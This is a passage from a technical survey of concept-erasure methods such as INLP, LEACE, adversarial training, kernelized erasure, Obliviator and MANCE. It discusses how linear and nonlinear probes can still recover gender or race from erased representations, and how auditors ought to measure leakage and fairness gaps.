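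Next they trained adversarial heads with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes. Heads with four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. This is strong evidence that the erased vectors still contained that information, and that a small amount of nonlinear computation can extract it. It's weaker evidence about the predictions of a real multiclass head, because for more than two classes the paper reports only adversarial heads. We still don't know how much the predictions of an ordinary head for all 28 professions would reveal about gender.

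An auditor can often measure directly what a classifier's predictions reveal about gender. If the head is fixed and outsiders see only its predicted labels, the auditor can run it on new biographies and count the women and men under each predicted profession. For 28 labels, this gives 28 proportions, which show everything that one label reveals about gender in that population. If outsiders also see the probabilities, these counts are not enough, because two people with the same label can have different probabilities. The auditor also has to repeat the count when the owner changes the head. An average over professions, such as the experiment's mean over 15 pairs, can hide one profession whose label reveals gender.

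The adversarial result matters when someone else can choose the head. An outside supplier could, for example, deliver a head whose labels look like ordinary categories but encode gender for anyone who knows the code. The auditor then can't rely on how ordinary profession heads behave, and linear guardedness gives no protection either when there are more than two classes.

Even for yes/no heads, a low probe score doesn't guarantee a small difference in rates through the 4ε bound. The bound requires the accuracy of the best possible linear rule, and a probe trained with log loss may miss that rule, as it does on the four points. It also requires equal numbers of women and men, or balanced accuracy. Setting ε to 0.02 in this experiment therefore doesn't establish that the rates differ by at most 4 percentage points.

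### Fairness gaps in the predictions

Many people who erase gender care less about whether a prediction reveals it than about whether the head makes more mistakes for women than for men. De-Arteaga and colleagues measure this with the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, the gap is the share of female nurses whom the head classifies as nurses minus the corresponding share for male nurses. A common summary is the root mean square of the gaps across professions.

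The gap in true positive rates between women and men can be zero when the predictions reveal gender, and large when they don't. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A perfect classifier has no gap. But it predicts "nurse" for 80% of women and 30% of men, so someone who guesses "woman" for each predicted nurse and "man" for each predicted surgeon is right 75% of the time.

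Now suppose another head predicts "nurse" for 55 people in each group, so its predictions reveal nothing about gender. Even with the fewest possible mistakes, it misses 25 of the 80 female nurses and calls 25 male surgeons nurses, so a quarter of its predictions are wrong. It finds 69% of the female nurses and all of the male nurses, a gap of 31 percentage points.

This conflict arises whenever the task label is associated with the concept. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) warns that the gap in true positive rates is then a poor indicator of fairness, because removing the attribute also lowers task performance. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that a representation can guarantee equal rates of positive predictions if its designer knows the population. But no representation can guarantee equalised odds, meaning equal true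 positive and false positive rates, for arbitrary tasks, because these rates depend on the correct labels, which differ between tasks.

For one known yes/no task, the reasoning behind the 4ε bound can be applied to the nurses alone. If no linear rule separates female from male nurses with a balanced accuracy above ½ + ε, then their true positive rates differ by at most 2ε. This argument fails for a head with 28 classes, which predicts "nurse" only when that class's score exceeds the other 27, a condition that is not a single linear rule.

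Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar idea in *Null It Out*. They acknowledge that hiding gender from a classifier doesn't in general equalise its true positive rates across genders, but report that the two correlate in their experiments. For those experiments, they changed INLP so that each round trains the gender classifier on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as one profession. The correlation therefore comes partly from erasing gender among people with the same task label, and may not hold for an eraser that ignores the label.

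Other studies found little connection between what a representation contains and how fair the predictions are. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared measures of bias inside 19 language models with measures of fairness in applications. The two did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy data and mismatched definitions. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) shows that a model's associations between protected attributes and value-loaded words can be independent of the fairness of its predictions. Both studies bear only indirectly on erasure, since neither measures bias with a probe on erased vectors.

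Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, come closer to an erasure audit. They trained classifiers to predict tweet sentiment and professions, using INLP, adversarial training and several other methods. For each classifier, they measured how well an attacker could recover the protected attribute from the hidden vectors and how much true positive rates differed between groups. They found no correlation between the two measurements, although they had expected a fairly strong one because both concerned the same task.

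Shen and colleagues' choice of methods may have contributed to this. Two of the methods try to make the predictions fairer without removing anything from the vectors. Another, called Gate, gives the classifier the demographic attribute as an input and trains it on balanced data, so they expected it to show high leakage and small gaps. Mixing such methods with erasers would weaken the correlation between leakage and gaps even if stronger erasure did reduce the gaps. A particular eraser may therefore still make a particular head fairer, but an auditor can't infer this from a probe score and has to compare the head's true positive rates before and after erasure.

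## A classifier retrained after erasure

Many people who use erased vectors have more freedom than the outsiders in the job-site example, who saw only a fixed head's answers. They receive the vectors themselves, with labels for some of the people, and can fit a new classifier. By then the eraser is fixed, while the classifier can adapt to whatever the eraser left behind. For a given eraser h, a predictive family V and a loss L, the best the adversary can do is

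min over f in V of E[ L(f(h(X)), Z) ]

Guardedness is a condition on this minimum, and the loss of any one classifier is only an upper bound on it.

Refitting matters even when nobody is trying to predict gender. *LEACE* reports that erasure on the BERT biographies lowered the profession head's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the summary gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore recovered 40% of the lost accuracy but undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap.

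### Adversaries trained alongside the encoder

Some erasers are trained against a classifier. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) describes an early version, in which an encoder produces the representation and a second network, the adversary, predicts the sensitive variable from it. The two train together, the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to do well on the task while raising the adversary's loss.

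A common way to train the encoder against the adversary is to put a gradient-reversal layer between them. In the forward pass, the layer passes the encoder's vector on unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the encoder's weights move in the direction that makes the adversary worse. A larger λ puts more weight on erasure relative to the task.

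A balanced attribute can still be present in the encoder's output when the adversary ends up at 50% accuracy. The encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, so the adversary may be out of date. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, and the adversary predicts gender from the first. If the encoder moves gender to the second coordinate, the adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, but a classifier fitted afterwards can predict gender without error.

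### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

To find out whether such leaks occur in practice, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets for two tasks. One was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They inferred these labels from the tweet's emojis, then deleted the emojis. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after deleting the mention. The attributes to hide were race, gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), each with two values. An automatic method assigned the race labels based on the user's location and words, so they largely track dialect. Annotators labeled gender and age by hand for 436 users.

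The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word, and its final state was the tweet's representation. The task classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that guessing would be 50% accurate for both the task and the attribute.

After training the encoder, Elazar and Goldberg kept it fixed and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets. They considered this the worst case for the attacker, because the encoder had been trained to remove the attribute from the same vectors the attacker had to learn from.

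| Task and attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Attacker after adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the in-training adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

In the first row, the in-training adversary had an accuracy of 49.0%. Reversing its answers would give 51%, so the attacker's lead over it is 5 points rather than 7. Adversarial training did remove some information. It cut the attacker's margin over guessing by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by less than a fifth for gender.

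To check whether the gap came from the encoder overfitting to its training tweets, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the attributes could be predicted even from tweets the encoder had trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%, higher than before.

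They then tried stronger adversaries, with uneven results:

- **Larger adversaries.** They raised the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 and left the attacker at 300. No larger adversary helped with race in the sentiment task. For age, 500 units brought the attacker down to 54.3%, but 5,000 units left it at 60.2%, above its accuracy with no adversarial training at all.
- **A larger λ.** With λ at 5, the attacker for age fell to 53.2%, the lowest figure for any attribute, and task accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.0%. The sentiment classifier did not learn its task at that setting.
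- **Several adversaries at once.** Five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced the attacker to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the main task could not be trained.

Elazar and Goldberg also reset the adversary to new random weights at intervals and trained it for several epochs before updating the encoder. Both changes should help if the adversary has fallen behind the encoder, but neither improved on the other methods, so this lag is probably not the whole explanation. They suspected that rare words also contributed, because the vectors for those words receive few updates during training. Tweets whose race label nearly all of ten attackers predicted correctly did contain rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly.

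When each sentiment class contained mostly one racial group, the attacker reached 73.5% without adversarial training and 60.6% with it. Training with five adversaries lowered the second figure to 58.6%, but every other change that left the task trainable made the leak worse. Elazar and Goldberg tested the attacker on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising sentiment.

### Later tests of adversarial training

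*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warned in 2018 that downstream users might recover a protected attribute if their models were more powerful than those used to hide it. But Elazar and Goldberg's attacker outperformed the adversary despite having the same architecture.

An attack with 56% accuracy reveals little about any one person, but later work found much larger leaks. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained networks to diagnose two conditions from chest X-rays, with an adversary that tried to predict the patient's sex. They used eight adversary strengths and five random seeds. Probes trained afterwards still recovered sex, with an average AUROC of about 0.95 for both conditions.

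Their results also suggest that the failure is specific to the method. In an exploratory comparison with a single seed, sex could be predicted from three versions of an adversarial ensemble with AUROCs between 0.521 and 0.771, compared with 0.961 for an ordinary network. Diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. The strongest version met the erasure criterion on the test data but not on the development data. Parikh and colleagues fitted normalising flows, which are invertible networks, to make the two sexes' distributions match, and this brought the best probe for the same diagnosis down to about 0.62.

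The choice of post-hoc attacker matters too. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 with automated machine learning, which searches over types of classifier and their settings. They concluded that deterministic methods that don't quantise the representation (round its numbers to a limited set of values) have serious trouble removing sensitive information, even when their output looks fair at first.

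### Repeating the projection

INLP makes refitting part of the eraser, because every round trains a new classifier on the vectors left by the last one. One round is rarely enough, as the earlier example of a coin flip and the same coin flip plus gender shows. Its four equally common points are:

```
women:  (1, 2)   (-1,  0)
men:    (1, 0)   (-1, -2)
```

A linear support vector machine finds the widest gap between the groups. Here it uses the second coordinate minus the first, which equals gender. Projecting onto the null space of this classifier replaces both coordinates with their average, which is 1.5 or −0.5 for women and 0.5 or −1.5 for men. The old classifier can no longer separate the groups, but a new one that predicts "woman" when the average is above 1 is right 75% of the time. A second round removes this direction too, which also erases the coin flip and leaves both coordinates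 at zero.

INLP can take many rounds on real vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors labelled by gender association. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before erasure, 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-chosen directions instead, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left accuracy at 80.7%.

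The experiment on BERT biographies used 300 classifiers. *LEACE* used INLP to remove part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from BERT's vectors. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 17 for the LEACE method, yet a classifier retrained after INLP still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

### Removing the difference of means

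For a binary concept, let d be the difference between the two group means. If an eraser projects away the direction of a classifier's weights w, the difference that remains is

d − (w·d / w·w) w

The remaining difference between the group means is zero only if w points along d. Otherwise, by the equal-means theorem, a refitted linear classifier can still beat the constant guess. A support vector machine's weights need not point along d, because the points nearest the gap determine them, however the rest of the group is distributed.

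In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues therefore project along d itself, a method they call Mean Projection. In the two-coordinate example, d is (0, 2), so one projection deletes the second coordinate and keeps the coin flip, and no refitted classifier can then find gender. In general, when classifiers are scored by a convex loss, Mean Projection and LEACE each take one step to prevent every refitted linear classifier from detecting the concept on the fitting data.

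Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiments with male-associated, female-associated and neutral words. A refitted linear classifier was right 34.9% of the time after INLP and 34.1% after Mean Projection, close to the one in three expected from guessing. INLP needed 10 to 15 projections, and Mean Projection needed two because there were three groups. INLP also raised the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but adding random projections after Mean Projection produced the same improvement, so it did not come from removing gender information.

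Mean Projection has a weakness if the auditor scores accuracy, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues do in their definition of guarding. A few outliers can pull a group's mean far from most of its members, as with the quarter of men at −3 in the one-number biographies, and a threshold can still separate most people. Their alternative uses the Tukey median, a point with as many of the group's members as possible on every side. This guarantees some misclassifications, but only about 1/(d + 1) of a group in d dimensions. They also prove that for some data no single projection can do much better. An auditor who requires chance-level accuracy may therefore need more than one projection, even though one is enough for log loss.

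### What a chance-level linear probe is worth

A fully trained linear probe always has an AUROC of 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. If someone fits LEACE on only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, the eraser removes the direction that joins their vectors. Both vectors become their average, so the probe scores exactly 0.5. The eraser removes the same direction from every other biography, but that direction is the difference between two particular people and may have little to do with gender.

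A probe run on the data used to fit the eraser can catch only programming errors, such as labels in the wrong order or an eraser applied to the wrong layer.

An ordinary split into training and test data doesn't solve the problem if the eraser and the probe share the training data. The fully trained probe then has zero weights and returns the same constant for new biographies, so its test score is again 0.5. Training and testing the probe on separate halves of the eraser's fitting data can also mislead. If the group means are equal overall, and each half contains the same numbers of women and men, the difference in means in one half is the exact opposite of the difference in the other. A probe that learns this difference from one half will tend to rank the other half in the wrong order, giving an AUROC below 0.5 that may look like extra protection.

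| Eraser fitted on | Probe trained on | Probe scored on | What a score near or below 0.5 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | Sample A | Sample A | The code does what the formula requires |
| Sample A | Sample A | New data | The same, because the probe is a constant |
| Sample A | Half of A | The other half of A | Mostly an effect of the fitting |
| Sample A | Sample B | New data | This probe, with this much data, found no usable linear signal |

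He and colleagues use the arrangement in the last row. They divide their images into five folds and hold one out for testing. They assign 80% of the people in the other four folds to the eraser's side and 20% to the attacker's, and keep a tenth of each share for validation. All images of one person stay together, so the attacker can't gain from having seen another picture of a test patient. On new data, the remaining squared difference between the group means tends to grow with the number of dimensions and shrink as the fitting sample grows.

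The new data also have to resemble the data the adversary will have. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that INLP assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the test data. If the likely attacker is another hospital, with different scanners and patients, the auditor should train and score the probe on vectors from a hospital that contributed no data to fitting the eraser.

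## A nonlinear attacker who holds the erased vectors

A nonlinear attacker may still be able to predict Z when a retrained linear probe scores at chance on new data. Like the hospital that attacks a partner's chest X-rays, this attacker holds the erased vectors, knows Z for some of the people, and can fit any model.

The accuracy formula for yes/no heads shows what such an attacker could achieve at best. When the two groups are equally large, any yes/no rule has an accuracy of ½ + d/2, where d is the difference between the groups' "yes" rates. A linear attacker has to answer "yes" on one side of a hyperplane. An attacker without restrictions can answer "yes" in any region S of the space, so the best possible accuracy is

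½ + ½ · max over S of | P(h(X) ∈ S | Z = 1) − P(h(X) ∈ S | Z = 0) |

The maximum is called the total variation distance between the two groups, and it is zero only if their distributions are identical. Nobody can compute it reliably from a sample of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of particular trained models, which depends heavily on which models they choose.

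### Differences in covariance and shape

LEACE applies the same affine map, with matrix M, to every vector. If the two groups have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀ before erasure, their covariances after erasure differ by M(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Mᵀ. For a binary concept, M removes only one direction, so a difference in variance along any other direction usually survives.

Suppose an erased vector contains one normally distributed number. Its average is 0 for both women and men, but its standard deviation is 1 for women and 3 for men. An attacker does best by guessing "woman" when the number lies between −1.57 and 1.57, and is right 74% of the time. If the vector contains ten such independent numbers, an attacker who adds up their squares is right 99% of the time. Small differences in variance across many coordinates can add up in the same way.

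Equal covariances don't stop a nonlinear attacker either. Suppose each woman's number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while each man's is 0 with probability 1/2, √2 with probability 1/4, and −√2 with probability 1/4. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a rule that checks whether the number's absolute value is 1 always identifies the group correctly.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (*MANCE*, 2026) measured how much of the leakage after LEACE comes from unequal variances. They took vectors from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used LEACE to erase one of three concepts, which were gender in the biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They then projected away the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most, and trained a new neural network to predict the concept.

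| Concept | Always guessing the majority | Network after LEACE | Network after LEACE and removal of two variance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

For sycophancy, the two directions accounted for almost everything the network could use, but for gender they accounted for only about a quarter of its lead over the majority guess. Avitan and colleagues found that removing a third direction brought no further reduction, which suggests that the rest lies in the shape of the distributions. But the vectors have between 896 and 5,376 dimensions, so many small differences in variance could also contribute.

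The original tests of INLP showed the same kind of leak. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the word vectors had fallen to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with one layer of ReLU units on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85% accuracy. They had expected this, since INLP is designed to stop only linear classifiers.

### Erasure in a kernel's feature space

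One response is to erase the concept from nonlinear features of the vector as well. A kernel k(x, y) equals the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y), where φ computes a list of features from a vector. For a vector with two coordinates, the degree-2 polynomial kernel has six features: a constant, x₁, x₂, their squares and the product x₁x₂. On the four points, x₁x₂ is 1 when the coordinates' signs agree and −1 when they differ, so a linear rule on these features identifies Z exactly. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features, and γ sets how quickly the similarity of two vectors falls with distance.

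In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues approximated φ with 1,024 features and used the R-LACE game to remove one direction from this feature space. To map the edit back to the original space, a network with two hidden layers is trained to produce a vector whose features match the projected ones as closely as possible.

They tested this on GloVe word vectors labelled as male-associated or female-associated. Before erasure, attackers using any of their kernels predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the attackers' accuracy after erasure, with one row for each kernel used for erasure. In the first column of results, the attacker uses the erasure kernel with the same settings. In the other columns, it uses either the kernel named at the top, with that kernel's own fixed settings, or a network with one hidden layer.

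| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Even mixture | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 49% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 49% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 59% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 49% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 64% | 97% |
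| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 49% | 97% |
| Even mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 49% | 97% |

The learned mixture as an attacker reached 97% or 98% in every row, and the sigmoid kernel stayed at 49%.

After linear erasure (fourth row), a linear attacker gets 54% and a polynomial attacker gets 98%. (The paper's introduction reports over 99% recovery after linear erasure, slightly higher than any figure in its results.) Replacing the linear eraser with a nonlinear one made almost no difference to the polynomial attacker or the network. Even a polynomial eraser protected only against a polynomial attacker with the same settings, and it did so unevenly, since that attacker's 59% is an average with a standard deviation of 15 points.

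Two other measurements did not reveal that a small network could still predict gender from the erased vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a word-association test, which compares how close male and female names are to words for scientific and artistic fields. The association fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 after erasure with any kernel, including the linear one. The vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only slightly, from 0.400 before erasure to between 0.387 and 0.396 after. An auditor with only these two results might conclude that erasure had removed much of the gender bias with little other damage to the vectors.

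The transfer test covers only GloVe vectors. On BERT vectors of the biographies, erasure with the Gaussian kernel lowered the accuracy of a linear profession classifier from 76.9% to 74.2%.

### Why the protection does not transfer

The example with equal means and variances shows why protection in one feature space can fail in another. The features x and x² have the same averages for women and men, so a log-loss classifier fitted to these two features can't beat a constant guess. But x⁴ is always 1 for women and averages 2 for men. A degree-4 polynomial kernel includes this feature, so an attacker who uses it can succeed where a degree-2 kernel fails. Changing a kernel's settings similarly changes its features, even if the kernel keeps its name.

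This explanation doesn't fully cover the Gaussian kernel. If its features have the same averages in both groups, the two distributions are identical and no attacker can succeed. An exact eraser for this kernel should therefore also have stopped the polynomial attackers and the network.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* falls short of this condition in two ways. It uses 1,024 approximate features instead of infinitely many, so it misses some differences between the groups. It also projects the features first and then looks for a vector that matches them. Usually no vector has exactly the projected features, so the network can only find one that comes close. The attacker computes new features from this vector, and nothing ensures that the groups' averages are equal. A Gaussian attacker with the eraser's own settings achieved 69%, which suggests that the match was often poor.

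### How Obliviator erases a concept

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, avoids the mismatch by computing the kernel on the erased vectors themselves. It minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n cases as

trace(K H L H) / n²

K contains the kernel values for every pair of erased vectors, L contains those for every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts averages. For a binary concept coded as 0 and 1, with a label kernel that multiplies the two codes, the criterion has a simple form. The covariance between the features and the label is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the share of cases with Z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average features. Therefore

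HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

Obliviator has to bring these averages together without losing useful information, so each round has two steps. First, a network with 256 hidden units learns to reduce the vectors' HSIC with gender while increasing their HSIC with the original vectors, the round's input and, if available, the profession labels. The second step searches for functions of the network's output that covary with the same three but have zero covariance with gender in the kernel features. The values of those functions are the next round's input.

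HSIC adds up many different dependencies into one number, so an optimiser can lower it by discarding weak but useful information, such as a faint signal for a rare profession. The second step reduces this risk by making the useful information more prominent after each round. The resulting vector can also have far fewer dimensions than the original. In one intermediate state, it had three dimensions, and attackers predicted gender with about 60% accuracy while a classifier still identified professions with about 85% accuracy.

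Akbari and colleagues estimate the kernel with only a few thousand random features, and the optimisation can stop at a poor solution, so they also had to test the vectors against attackers.

### Ten attackers, and one that the networks missed

Earlier papers, including the one that introduced the eraser FaRM, often used scikit-learn's default neural network as the attacker. Akbari and colleagues used ten attackers and reported the highest accuracy any of them achieved. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, each trained from a different random start. The other seven were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and different values of the kernel parameter γ and of C, the penalty for misclassifying training examples.

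One test used a simpler eraser, a single network with four hidden layers trained once on the HSIC objective instead of over Obliviator's many rounds. All the neural-network attackers predicted gender at chance from its output, but a support vector machine with γ = 10 and C = 10 was about 80% accurate.

Akbari and colleagues then reduced the number of dimensions with the second step of their method and retrained the networks, which now did about as well as the support vector machine. The reduction can't have added information about gender, so the original networks had failed to use information that was already there. An audit with only neural networks would have passed this eraser.

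They also tried random forests (collections of decision trees) and networks with five hidden layers, but both recovered less gender information from Obliviator's vectors than the original ten attackers did. As erasure progressed, the five-layer network's accuracy fell close to chance even on its own training examples, which suggests that women's and men's vectors overlapped. This is useful evidence, but a network can also fail to fit its training data because the problem is hard to optimise, as the earlier case shows.

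### Results and trade-off curves

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP and four nonlinear erasers. FaRM spreads out the vectors of people with the same value of the concept, and KRaM does this with a kernel. AdS trains the language model against an adversary, and kSAL removes covariance with the concept in a kernel's feature space. On BERT vectors, the ten attackers were near chance against Obliviator but not against any other method. For the competing methods, the table gives the smallest gap that any of them achieved between the attackers and the majority guess. The race labels on the tweets reflect dialect.

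| Data and concept | BERT fine-tuned for the task | BERT left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 14 points | 8 points |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment, race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Tweets labelled by mention of a user, race | 12 points | 12 points |

Whether this protection is worth having depends on how much it reduces task accuracy. Many papers report only the final state of an eraser, but Akbari and colleagues measured both task accuracy and the attackers' accuracy after each round, which gives a curve of task accuracy against protection. The next table gives points on four such curves, for tweets encoded by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. Each column heading is the percentage of happy tweets written in African-American English, and the percentage for sad tweets is 100% minus that. In the last column, for example, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets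 are in African-American English. The entries are the accuracy of a sentiment classifier.

| Attackers' accuracy for race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing the attackers' accuracy to 55% lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, but by almost 15 points in the most skewed dataset. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the dependence, which makes a good solution harder to find.

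However, some of the loss is unavoidable. If both sentiments are equally common and the data have the 80% skew, a classifier whose predictions are independent of race must label the same share of tweets happy in both dialects. But 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy and only 20% in the other, so at least 30% of the predictions are wrong. Accuracy on such data therefore can't exceed 70% after any erasure that makes the vectors independent of race.

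The shape of the curve also depends on the model that produced the vectors. When Obliviator used profession labels and vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. The loss was greater with BERT vectors. On GPT-2 vectors, FaRM and KRaM lowered profession accuracy to near chance. An auditor who looked only at the gender attack could mistake this damage for successful erasure.

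The last few points of accuracy take the longest to remove. Without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy on unchanged BERT vectors from 99.4% to 70%, another 135 seconds to reach 60%, and 324 more to reach chance. Stopping at 60% saves two thirds of the time but leaves a signal that an attacker can use.

### Density matching and probe-guided erasers

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, have the same goal as Obliviator but use a much simpler eraser. Their method, LEOPARD, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ between the groups' average kernel features. For a binary concept, HSIC is the square of this distance multiplied by p²(1 − p)², so with the same kernel both methods push the same distance towards zero.

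LEOPARD is an orthogonal projection, so it deletes some directions and leaves everything else unchanged. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer allows more thorough erasure but loses more information. Because the optimiser may leave small differences between the class means, a second version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

Saillenfest and Lemberger argue for projections partly because they can't be undone. FaRM and KRaM train networks that start out invertible and become only nearly non-invertible during training. If an eraser is exactly invertible, an attacker who knows the inverse can recover the original vector, even if standard classifiers do badly on the erased one. But a projection can't reshape a distribution. In the example with ten normally distributed numbers, men's standard deviation is three times women's in every direction, so any projection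 that keeps at least one direction preserves that difference.

Saillenfest and Lemberger define nonlinear erasure as preventing a nonlinear predictor, "such as an MLP" (a multilayer neural network), from recovering the concept. Obliviator's four-layer test shows why a neural network alone is too weak a standard for this definition.

Other erasers use a nonlinear probe to determine how to change the vectors. IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection) works like a nonlinear version of INLP. In each round, it trains a probe and moves every vector towards the probe's decision boundary, where the probe can't separate the groups. A new probe may have a different boundary, so IGBP has to repeat the process.

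MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, also follows a probe but is designed to avoid moving vectors into regions where no natural vector would lie. For each vector, it finds the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary, then changes the vector only along those directions, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two variance directions.

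They ran 119 comparisons, 39 on the language models and concepts described earlier and 80 on attributes of face images. In each, they measured accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession, and selected the best erasure that lowered this accuracy by no more than a set amount. The table shows how far a new network's accuracy on the erased concept exceeded that of always guessing the most common class, averaged over the language settings in which a method stayed within the limit. The number of those settings is in brackets.

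| Eraser | Control loss of at most 1 point | Control loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points (38) | 18.6 points (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 points (38) | 13.7 points (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 points (37) | 9.4 points (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 points (39) | 4.0 points (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points (33) | 0.0 points (38) |

Obliviator's average combines very different results for different concepts. The network could recover almost nothing about safety from the erased vectors, but it could still recover gender in all 13 models when the control loss was limited to 5 points. On gender, it beat the majority guess by 24.6 points for Mistral-7B and 15.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

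These results don't directly contradict those of Akbari and colleagues, who let Obliviator run until gender prediction was near chance and accepted any resulting loss in profession accuracy. Avitan and colleagues also fitted the erasers on only 7,200 examples per setting, which makes HSIC harder to estimate. Their paper's counts are also inconsistent. One table shows Obliviator within the one-point limit in all 39 settings, with the average leakage given above, while another shows it within the limit in only 13, with no leakage in any of them. The leaks for individual models are therefore easier to interpret than the average.

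The scores for MANCE++ have their own weakness because the method and its test use the same kind of attacker. Neural networks guide the erasure, and a smaller neural network with 128 hidden units tests it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* shows that protection against one kind of attacker may offer little protection against another. Someone should attack the erased vectors with at least the seven support vector machines from the Obliviator study before we call MANCE++ secure against nonlinear attackers in general.

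### What a set of attackers can establish

The attackers tested in an audit are only a small part of all possible functions, so the highest accuracy among them is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Adding another attacker can raise this bound but never lower it.

Chance variation can inflate even the lower bound. With 2,400 test vectors, the accuracy of an attacker who only guesses has a standard error of about one percentage point. The best of ten such independent attackers would score about 1.5 points above chance on average. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the best attacker on one set of vectors and reporting its accuracy on another.

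The concept can also remain fully readable in a form that standard models are bad at learning. In the earlier example of twenty random signs, where Z depends on whether the number of minus signs is even, changing any one sign changes Z, so each vector's closest neighbours all have the opposite label. These neighbours will mislead a support vector machine that relies on nearby examples, and a neural network will be hard to train by small adjustments.

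Real erasers are unlikely to produce exactly this pattern, but they can produce milder versions. HSIC with a smooth kernel hardly responds to fine detail, so an eraser can lower it by mixing women's and men's vectors at a small scale without making their distributions equal. Akbari and colleagues warn that such shuffling is not enough, because an attacker may be able to reverse it.

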